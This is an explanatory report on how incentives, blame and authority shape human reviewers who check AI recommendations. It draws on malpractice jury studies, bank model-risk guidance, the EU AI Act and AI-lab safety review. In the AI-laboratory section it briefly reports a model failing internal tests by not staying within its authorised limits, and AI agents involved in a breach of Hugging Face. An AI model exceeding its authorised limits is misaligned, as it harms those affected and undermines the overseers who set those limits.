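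Two anecdotes show how disclosing AI use can backfire. Entrepreneur's *Did AI Help With the Work?*, relaying Business Insider's reporting, describes Deepak, an IT worker who told his managers that AI coding agents did his routine work. He said his managers then began crediting AI with all his good results and delayed a promotion he had expected. Aubrey, a healthcare analyst, had used the chatbot Claude for a small part of a project that took her more than a year. By her account, her manager told senior leaders that she had built it in a minute with AI, and later cited the presentation in a negative annual review. Both accounts lack the managers' side, and two cases can't show how common the problem is.

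Other workers exaggerate their AI use or expertise. ITPro's *Faking it* describes a survey of 1,000 American workers in which 48% admitted doing so to colleagues or leaders. The survey comes from Visier, which sells workforce analytics and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The figure also combines inflated use with inflated skill, which are different problems. Still, one would expect workers to exaggerate their AI use where employers reward it and to conceal it where employers treat it as a sign of weakness.

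An organisation needs accurate evidence of how its staff use AI. If staff hide the fact that AI wrote a draft, colleagues won't know to check it for the AI's usual mistakes. If staff claim that AI did work they did themselves, the organisation will overrate the system and may cut the time it allows for review.

Asking employees directly how much they use AI encourages them to give whichever answer seems safest. Several managers interviewed by ITPro suggest asking them instead to describe a recent piece of work, including what they asked the AI for, how they checked the result and what they changed. One of these managers, Gareth Hoyle, who runs a digital agency, has a shared channel where staff post prompts that failed as well as ones that worked. This is practical advice rather than tested evidence, but such details are harder to fake than a number of hours saved.

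The insurer already logs what its AI recommended, so it doesn't need reviewers to admit that they agreed with it, but it must decide who sees the log. The people who maintain the system need the agreement rates, but Almog's results are a good reason to keep those rates out of appraisals. Managers can check whether a reviewer approves claims without reading them by using planted errors and second reviews, which don't penalise reviewers for agreeing with the AI when it is right.

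## Protecting people who challenge from blame

A reviewer who overrides the AI leaves a record that a manager or a customer's lawyer can later use against them. If the AI was right, the reviewer takes all the blame for the override, whereas the blame for following a wrong recommendation falls partly on the software and the managers who bought it. Even a small difference in blame can cancel out the incentive from a bonus for correct overrides.

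The table adds blame to the hypothetical insurer's $20 bonus and $5 deduction. It expresses blame as the amount the reviewer would pay to avoid it.

| Outcome | Insurer's loss | Bonus or deduction | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | None | None | None |
| Uncaught error | $2,000 | None | $5, after sharing it with others |
| Correct override | None | +$20 | None |
| Wrongful override | $500 | −$5 | $7, carried alone |

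Suppose a reviewer has read a file and thinks there is a 32% chance that the recommendation is wrong. Overriding it would save the insurer an average of $300 and add $3 to the reviewer's expected pay. But overriding carries an expected $4.76 of blame (68% × $7 for a wrong override), compared with $1.60 for accepting (32% × $5 for a wrong acceptance). The extra $3.16 of blame outweighs the $3, so the reviewer accepts, and the $2 difference between the two blame amounts costs the insurer an average of $300.

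More generally, let *B*ₐ be the blame for wrongly accepting and *B*ₒ the blame for wrongly overriding. The reviewer overrides only if the chance that the AI is wrong is above

(5 + *B*ₒ)/(25 + *B*ₐ + *B*ₒ)

With no blame, this threshold is 20%, the same as the insurer's own break-even point. If *B*ₐ is $5 and *B*ₒ is $20, it rises to 50%. Setting both penalties at $20 still gives a threshold of 38%. The threshold stays at 20% only if the insurer removes both penalties or makes the penalty for wrongly accepting four times the penalty for wrongly overriding, which matches the ratio of its losses.

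The insurer could instead try to offset the blame by raising the bonus and the deduction. With *B*ₐ at $5 and *B*ₒ at $20, it would have to quadruple both just to bring the threshold down to 32%, so reducing the blame is probably cheaper.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists

The best evidence on unequal blame comes from experiments on medical malpractice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, a stroke patient had bleeding in the brain. The share of participants who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

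| AI's role in the brain-bleed case | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Radiologists were blamed only slightly less when a wrong AI had agreed with them. Each of the five conditions had at most about 270 people, so this six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The increase in blame when the AI was right is too large to explain that way. The asymmetry therefore came mainly from an extra penalty for contradicting a correct AI.

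When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. On its own, this effect would make agreeing with the AI even safer for radiologists. But Bernstein says that people who know the AI is imperfect also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a follow-up study, tested whether jurors care how the radiologist reached the decision. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The share was 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing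 the AI's result, even though the final decision and the harm to the patient were the same.

The insurer could copy this on unusual claims by asking reviewers to record a provisional view before they see the recommendation. The record would show that an override was more than a reaction against the AI. But a second reading takes time, and the medical news outlet AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether it would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem too.

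Radiologists' fear of blame can also harm patients. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from doing so. Patients may then have follow-up tests they don't need.

### How people judge doctors who reject treatment advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied treatment rather than diagnosis. In March 2020, they asked a representative sample of American adults about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

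Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts leave the verdict to a jury. They also added German adults for comparison. Arranging the ratings by the dose the doctor gave separates the effect of contradicting the AI from the effect of departing from normal practice.

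| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among Americans, contradicting the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 points in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave. The German results point the same way but are less consistent, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

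Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. The smaller American gap in 2023 doesn't fit that prediction. But Tacconelli and colleagues worded the question differently and told participants to imagine themselves as jurors, so some of the difference may come from the study's design rather than a change in public attitudes.

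In both the radiology and chemotherapy studies, people judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting correct AI advice than for following wrong advice. Normal practice gave more protection in the chemotherapy study. A doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation could at least point to the standard dose, and in 2023 participants rated that decision about as reasonable as accepting the advice. A radiologist who misses a bleed has no such defence. The chemotherapy study had no version without AI, so it can't show whether following the AI protects a doctor or contradicting it adds a penalty. Bernstein's results suggest the effect is mostly a penalty for contradicting the AI.

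Both sets of experiments used short written cases, without the opposing expert witnesses of an American trial, and measured blame only after harm had occurred. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is sure the advice is wrong should consider how likely it is to hurt the patient, and that this risk can outweigh the legal advantage of following it.

### Judges and other decision-makers

The asymmetry doesn't appear in every study. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the judge slightly more when the judge had agreed with an algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or overridden it (by 6%) than when the judge had decided alone. In a second experiment, with a new sample, neither difference was significant.

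Some participants apparently thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm was neglecting the duty to use their own judgment. The public may therefore expect a judge to be independent of a machine in a way that it doesn't expect of a radiologist. People who trusted experts more tended to blame the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm.

Decision-makers may still expect more blame for a mistake if they rejected an AI's recommendation than if they followed it, even if the public wouldn't judge them that way. The bail judges discussed earlier became more lenient when an algorithm recommended it, perhaps because they expected the recommendation to protect them from some of the blame. Ozer and colleagues also cite a New Yorker report about a school therapist who suggested he was unlikely to go against an AI assessment that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable. The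 blame that reviewers expect affects their decisions, so an insurer should ask them what they think would happen after each kind of mistake.

A colleague's agreement may protect someone from blame slightly more than the AI's. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that participants held people less responsible for following human advice than for following AI advice, but didn't punish them less. The difference in responsibility was tiny, so the main reason to ask a colleague about a doubtful claim is still to get the claim right.

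### Accountability for process and for outcome

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision. Outcome accountability covers how the decision turned out, while process accountability covers how the reviewer made it, including what they read and whether their reasons fitted the evidence.

Outcome accountability works badly for overrides, because a good override often turns out to be wrong. If a reviewer overrode ten AI recommendations that each had a 32% chance of being wrong, the overrides would together save the insurer $3,000 on average, but the reviewer would be wrong about seven times. A manager who asked for an explanation after each of those mistakes would soon teach the reviewer to stop overriding the AI.

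Process accountability avoids this, but only if the person asking for the explanation has no obvious favourite answer. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, argue that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. One danger, and the central finding of Tetlock (1985) in *Accountability*, is that people who know what their audience wants to hear will fit their explanations to it at the expense of accuracy. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability could similarly lead advertising staff in a simulated meeting to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate.

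At the insurer, a reviewer who has to explain decisions to the manager who bought the AI will probably find good reasons to agree with it. The insurer should pick experienced staff at random to assess reviewers' decisions, so that reviewers can't guess which answer will please their assessor.

### Making people accountable while they use automation

Most experiments on accountability and automation bias come from aviation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes students in a simplified flying task who knew that their gauges were always right and that an automated aid was sometimes wrong. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, they still followed it in about four cases out of six.

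Accountability can weaken this tendency. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions could reduce automation bias in flight simulations, according to *Check the box!* (2023). In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues also reported that people who saw themselves as accountable for either were significantly less prone to the bias.

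Results with professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Whether the pilots already felt accountable did seem to matter. But the researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

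It is still unclear whether holding people accountable reduces overreliance on current AI. *Check the box!* tested a hiring dashboard and found that people checked the system's recommendations more when told it could make errors, but not when told they were responsible for the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment that varies whether people are accountable for an AI forecasting tool's errors, is due to run until December 2027.

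These results may conflict less than they seem to. *Check the box!* points out that being responsible for a task is different from having to justify a decision. An on-screen notice saying "you are responsible for this decision" doesn't require the reviewer to explain anything. An insurer shouldn't rely on such a notice, and could better use the space to show the AI's measured error rate.

### Rules for judging an override

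**A reviewer's decision should be judged on what they knew at the time.** This is hard because mistakes look obvious afterwards. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that even lay jurors can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, and that they then find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who missed it.

The insurer should therefore save each file as it stood when the reviewer decided. An assessor who doesn't know how the claim turned out should then read the file and judge whether a competent reviewer could have made the same decision. The assessor should be given overrides that proved right as well as ones that proved wrong, so that they don't guess that every file contains a mistake.

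**Reviewers should be asked for the same justification whether they accept or override a recommendation.** Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases treats both decisions alike, whereas the Home Office form requires reasons only for a rejection. The insurer's five-minute form takes reviewers about 225 minutes a week for about 45 overrides. Replacing it with five-minute explanations of 50 randomly chosen decisions would take 250 minutes. Reviewers should learn that a case is in the sample only after deciding it, and should give their reasons before anyone knows the outcome.

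**Punish recklessness, not mistakes.** A reviewer is reckless if they knowingly ignore a serious risk that they had the time and means to deal with. The same standard should apply to acceptances and overrides:

| What the reviewer did | Response |
|---|---|
| Read the file and made a reasonable decision that proved wrong | No penalty; private feedback |
| Read the file but repeatedly misjudged the evidence | Training, simpler claims or a different job |
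| Decided without reading because the quota left no time | Managers change the quota |
| Decided without reading despite having time | A warning, then discipline |
| Invented reasons, hid evidence or decided out of favouritism or prejudice | Discipline |

The measure in the third row protects reviewers from blame for their managers' choices. Under the quotas in the audit, a reviewer who met the target could check only two files in 100. An insurer that kept those quotas could not fairly punish anyone over the other 98.

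**The organisation should answer complaints in its own name.** A customer's letter about a wrongful override should go to the insurer, not to the reviewer. Internal rules can't bind a court, but the insurer can promise to pay the legal costs of anyone who acted in good faith. It can also keep records of what the reviewer read and when, because mock jurors in a Penn State study were more forgiving of a radiologist who had looked twice.

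### Psychological safety

Written rules protect people only if they believe the rules will be followed. Psychological safety is a shared belief within a team that members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without being humiliated or punished. Members may still feel uncomfortable at times, and standards can still be high. For example, a reviewer can feel safe saying "I think the AI is wrong" and still expect tough questions about why.

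How leaders respond to disagreement probably affects this belief more than a policy does. The studies of accountability support this indirectly, since they show that people adjust what they say to the known views of whoever they answer to. Former naviHealth employees said managers talked of retraining staff who kept asking for longer stays. If so, anyone who heard them learned which opinion the managers welcomed.

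Reassurance alone may not be enough, since it didn't stop Almog's freelancers from worrying about how their use of AI would look. Encouragement seems more promising, judging by the field experiment with loan officers. Neither study measured how a manager's reaction to one challenge affects the next.

The insurer could measure this itself by comparing how often reviewers override the AI in the month before and the month after a manager criticises one of their wrongful overrides, with colleagues who handle similar claims as a control group. A drop in correct overrides is a sign that the criticism did harm, while a drop only in wrongful ones means that the reviewer learned something.

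When a reviewer wrongly overrides the AI, their manager can ask what they saw in the file, thank them for explaining it and say plainly why the AI was right. The manager should also ask the same question about some of the recommendations that reviewers accepted, or reviewers will notice that they are called to a meeting only when they disagree with the AI.

### Whether protection shelters poor judgment

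People who face no blame for bad overrides may make more of them. An insurance reviewer who overturned 28% of correct recommendations, as participants in the used-car experiment did, would do more harm than good on the average claim.

But the insurer can find such a reviewer without punishing individual mistakes. If it re-examines a random fifth of each reviewer's decisions, it will see about 80 correct recommendations per reviewer in a month. A careful reviewer would have overturned one or two of them, and the poor one about 23. The insurer can then retrain the poor reviewer or move them to other work without deciding that any single override deserved blame.

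Smaller differences take much longer to detect. A reviewer who overturns 4% of correct recommendations would make about ten wrongful overrides in a quarter's sample, compared with five for a colleague who overturns 2%. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. In such cases, protection from blame does cover some reviewers with mediocre judgment, but blaming people for individual mistakes would mostly punish them for bad luck.

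If the insurer excused every wrongful override but still attached $20 of blame to each uncaught error, the threshold for overriding would fall from 20% to 11%, and reviewers would reject many recommendations that the insurer would rather they accepted. The insurer should therefore give the same protection to a reviewer who read the file carefully and agreed with an AI that turned out to be wrong.

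## Giving reviewers independence and authority in banks and AI laboratories

A reviewer who reports that an AI system is faulty may cause a manager to lose a whole project, whereas overriding a single recommendation takes only a few minutes of the manager's time. The same manager may decide the reviewer's next pay rise. A bonus for reporting faults works poorly in this situation, because the manager can take the money back in other ways or ignore the report.

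Suppose a reviewer at the hypothetical insurer suspects that the AI underpays a whole category of claims. Writing up the evidence would take five hours, or $300 of effort at $1 a minute. The insurer pays $1,000 for any report that leads to a fix. But the manager who bought the AI also appraises the reviewer, who sees a 20% chance that a report will cost them a $3,000 pay rise. Reporting is worthwhile only if

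*qR* > *T* + *rD*

Here *q* is the chance that managers act on the report, *R* is the reward if they do, *T* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *r* is the chance of retaliation and *D* is the damage it does. With these figures, *q* must be above 90%.

If somebody else appraises the reviewer and the risk of retaliation disappears, a 30% chance that managers will act on a report is enough to make writing it worthwhile. But if managers act on only one report in ten, the expected reward is $100, and even a fully protected reviewer has no financial reason to write a report. The insurer could pay for every report, whether or not managers act on it, but would save nothing from nine in ten of them.

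### Effective challenge in banks

American bank supervisors have worked on this problem for years, because banks relied on statistical models to approve loans, value assets and measure risk long before they used chatbots. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), is usually called SR 11-7.

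Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They judge the whole model. A loan officer who overrides a credit score changes one decision, while a validator, who tests whether the model works, may get the bank to stop using it.

According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the people who challenge a model work separately from those who built it, and when pay and company culture support such challenges. Competence includes technical skill and knowledge of the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and the backing of senior managers.

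The regulators suggested that banks tie validators' pay and appraisals "directly to the quality of model validations and the degree of critical, unbiased review". Validators would then be rewarded for reviewing well rather than for rejecting models, so one who thoroughly tests a sound model and approves it would still earn the reward. The regulators gave no formula for measuring quality. A bank could ask a second expert to repeat a random sample of validations, much as the insurer re-examines a sample of claims.

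They were more specific about authority, saying that validators should be able to challenge developers and users and take their findings higher up. The validators' manager should have enough standing to get problems fixed promptly. If validators find serious deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until those deficiencies are fixed.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also proposed testing validators' influence by looking for actual cases where a validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. An auditor could apply this test in almost any organisation. If validators have reported 20 serious problems in two years and managers have fixed none of them, the validators' formal authority has little practical effect. A record with no reported problems is harder to interpret, because the models may have been good or the validators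 may have stopped looking.

A bank can't leave this work to the people who use a model, because they mostly question the parts that affect their own results or pay, and are less likely to question an error in their favour. At the insurer, a manager with a bonus for keeping payouts low would soon complain if the AI overpaid customers, but might think it was working well if it underpaid them.

The 2011 guidance draws on supervisors' and banks' experience, not on experiments, so it can't show how much each condition contributes. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is better evidence that independence matters.

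### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge but describes it differently.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and organisational standing and influence |
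| Pay | Banks can tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews | A general warning about misaligned incentives |
| Separation | Validators generally don't build or use the model | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific mention | Excluded |

The regulators now mention incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest, where groups such as developers and validators report to different managers and have different reasons to approve a model. They advise banks to define responsibilities clearly but don't suggest how to pay anyone. They also state that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) calls this a notable shift from the detail in earlier guidance on reporting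 lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers.

The guidance also carries less legal weight now. Examiners long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The new text sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices.

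The case for the change is reasonable. A bank can put validators in a separate department and still have them approve everything. Orrick also reports complaints that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. But an outsider can check reporting lines and pay before anything goes wrong, while judging how rigorous a validation is takes an expert and considerable time.

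Validators may also have lost some bargaining power. Under the 2011 guidance, they could warn the head of a lending department that examiners would object to an untested model. That warning is probably less persuasive now, although this is an inference from the change in enforcement, and many banks may keep their existing arrangements. The 2011 wording is still more useful than the new wording for designing incentives outside banking, because it identifies what to reward.

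The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to a system that uses a language model to read the application and recommend a decision. It also excludes simple rule-based software, so it would not cover a bank's equivalent of the Home Office's immigration tool. The regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance. Until they issue further guidance, banks have to choose controls for the excluded systems under their general risk management.

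### Reviewers of generative AI in banks

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that helps its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The framework focuses on generative systems and agents that can act by themselves.

A reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action, according to *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Large volumes of approvals or monitoring that leaves too little time to step in may undermine oversight. Examiners are to look more closely where an error would do more harm or be harder to reverse. A simple agent that can move customers' money may therefore need more oversight than a sophisticated model that only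 drafts internal documents.

The hypothetical insurer's original quotas would fail this standard on capacity, although its reviewers had the authority to reject any recommendation.

However, a reviewer can have all four things and still have no reason to use them. A bank could train its reviewers, give them the full file, allow them ten minutes a case and let them stop any payment, but promote whoever approves the most payments. To find this out, an examiner would also have to look at how the bank pays and promotes its reviewers.

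The framework also puts little pressure on banks. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), it creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. However, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that American regulators are asking banks whether people remain involved in key decisions and how the banks can shut down autonomous systems. A bank could truthfully answer that people are involved even if its reviewers approve everything without reading it.

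### When a reviewer should be able to pause the system

The evidence a reviewer needs before pausing an AI system should depend on the cost of a pause. Suppose the insurer has automated its 600 routine claims a week, and a reviewer suspects that an update has raised the error rate from 0.5% to 5%. Returning those claims to full review would take 90 extra hours a week. The insurer would lose about $11 per check (roughly $6,600 a week) if the reviewer is mistaken, and gain $61.50 per check ($36,900 a week) if the reviewer is right. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the suspicion has more than about a 15% chance of being correct.

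A manager whose targets depend on the backlog will want much stronger evidence, because the 90 hours appear in the manager's figures and most of the prevented errors don't. The insurer could let any reviewer with a documented suspicion return a group of claims to full review for one week while experienced staff re-examine a random sample of 200. The staff should find about ten errors if the reviewer is right and about one if the update did no harm.

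The manager could still restart the automation early, but would have to send written reasons to someone outside the claims department, such as the head of risk. That person should also appraise the reviewer's work on the suspected fault. This would cost the insurer very little and would stop the manager from rejecting a challenge by ignoring it.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to give reviewers authority over the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies that supply these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority,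 and give them the support they need.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

Neither article mentions reviewers' pay, quotas or promotion. A regulator might read "support" as including enough time to check, but a company could comply with the wording on authority and still reward reviewers for approving quickly. EU data protection law gives stronger protection to one kind of internal critic, the data protection officer. An organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. An organisation could voluntarily give the same protection to the people who validate its AI.

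The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but doesn't name claims settlement, so the duties might not apply to the hypothetical insurer's system.

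### Safety reviewers at AI laboratories

Safety reviewers at an AI laboratory have a job like that of bank validators, but a negative finding may delay the company's most important product. Many employees also own shares in the company. If a delay would reduce the value of those shares, a reviewer who owns some has a financial reason to approve the launch, even without pressure from managers.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assessed risks and made a recommendation, but the company's leaders decided whether to follow it, and the board could reverse their decision. Employees could report suspected breaches under a separate policy on raising concerns. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to a designated officer. It also promised a policy that would protect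 them from retaliation and send complaints about that officer to the board. Both companies revise these documents often, so their current arrangements may differ.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, put some of this protection into law. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The ban lowers the risk of retaliation and the updates make a report harder to ignore, but neither gives the reviewer power to delay a launch.

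Pay can discourage people from challenging a company even after they leave it. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI dropped the terms. An employee who had read the terms could reasonably have worried about speaking up, even if OpenAI would never have enforced them.

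One can apply the 2011 bank guidance to an AI laboratory by asking whether the quality of safety reviewers' work affects their pay and promotion, and whether whoever decides them has a stake in the launch.

Test results can hold back a product. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it failed to stay reliably within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

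The decision doesn't establish that OpenAI's reviewers have real authority, because the company's leaders may have wanted the delay themselves. OpenAI's agents had been involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that year, so another failure would have been especially damaging. A much better test of the reviewers' authority would be whether they could stop a launch against the leaders' wishes, on evidence that people could reasonably dispute.

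Outside evaluators may be more independent. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that laboratories embed third-party evaluators. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Any effect of these commitments on the laboratories' decisions is still a prediction.

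Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can see problems that it might leave out of a published report, but they may come to depend on the goodwill of the people they assess. If the laboratory chooses and pays them, they have the same reason to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors did. Paying them from a common fund would remove much of that pressure. They would also need the right to publish their findings or take them to the board, because the laboratory could otherwise ignore those findings in private.

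### Appointed devil's advocates and real dissenters

An organisation that rarely hears objections could appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose task is to argue against a proposal whatever they think of it. As an incentive, this has the advantage that nobody can fairly blame the devil's advocate for objecting, because a manager asked them to.

An assigned objection seems to stimulate less thought than a sincere one. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who really held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate, who differed in what the group knew about their true opinion. The authentic dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of them. Even a devil's advocate known to believe the assigned position did less well, which suggests that playing a role weakens an argument even when the speaker means it.

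In a related experiment, reported in *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and other colleagues, 2001), people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A group that hears a staged objection may therefore become more confident without having examined its plan any better.

Devil's advocates can still be better than no dissent. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986), groups that used one made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared devil's advocacy with real disagreement. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their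 preferred choice, and devil's advocacy had a weaker effect. All four studies used group exercises without AI, so they are more relevant to a meeting about whether to adopt an AI system than to a reviewer working alone on a file.

The insurer could use these findings when it decides whether to automate another kind of claim. Before the meeting, each of the ten reviewers would privately write down the error rate they expect. Whoever gives the highest figure would get a day to gather evidence and then present the case against automation. The insurer would hear from someone who has real doubts, and the invitation would give that person some of the protection that a devil's advocate has. If all ten expect very few errors, the insurer could appoint a devil's advocate, but it would learn more by using the day to re-examine a random sample of claims of that kind.

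## Rewarding learning from errors and overrides

A reviewer with enough independence and authority to challenge an AI still has to learn where the AI makes mistakes. Much of that learning comes from checks that find no errors and overrides that turn out to be wrong, but a bonus based on monthly results penalizes reviewers for both.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer replaces its AI, and nobody yet knows where the new one fails. A reviewer has time for 80 checks this month and can choose the claims. Moderately complex claims are a safe choice. If 4% of the AI's recommendations on them are wrong, the $20 bonus and $5 deduction will net the reviewer about 54 cents a check, or $44 for the month. The reviewer could instead check ten claims of each of eight routine types. If the new AI is wrong on 20% of one type and 0.5% of the others, those checks will earn about $30. If no type is faulty, the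 reviewer will lose about $1.50.

A cautious reviewer will stay with the familiar claims. But if the insurer handles 75 claims of the faulty type each week, the AI gets 15 of them wrong, which costs $30,000.

### Tolerating early failure and rewarding later success

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a worker who can use a familiar method, try a new one or shirk, in each of two periods. The familiar method succeeds with a known probability *p*. The new method has a lower expected chance of success, *m*, but one success would raise the estimate to *m*′, which is higher than *p*. A worker who tries the new method keeps it after a success and goes back to the familiar one after a failure. Leaving effort aside, this produces at least as many successes on average as using the familiar method twice if

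*m* + *mm*′ + (1 − *m*)*p* ≥ 2*p*

With *p* at 50%, *m* at 45% and *m*′ at 70%, the left side is 1.04 and the right side is 1, so the new method is worth trying, although it will probably fail the first time.

An employer who can't see which method a worker chose has to use pay to encourage the new one. In Manso's model, the cheapest contract that does this pays nothing for success in the first period, because the familiar method is most likely to produce it. The contract pays for success in the second period, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. It may also reward early failure, if failure is a strong enough sign that the worker tried something new and the familiar method would otherwise be too tempting.

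The employer also has to commit to the later reward in advance and tell the worker how the first attempt went. Threatening to dismiss people who fail discourages shirking but can push them back to the familiar method. Ordinary performance pay works well when the employer only wants people to repeat a known method, so the insurer needs a different scheme only while it is learning about a new AI.

People may not believe a promise to tolerate failure. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches and had a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year, and its leader explained that the rest of the bank wouldn't accept the team if it had too many failures.

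### The lemonade stand experiment

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory with a computer game in which participants ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Participants chose the location, price, colour, and sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried another location. The most profitable strategy was to sell a very different lemonade near a school.

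The researchers randomly assigned participants to pay schemes. Each of the three schemes below had 46 to 51 people. The game's currency was the franc, worth one cent.

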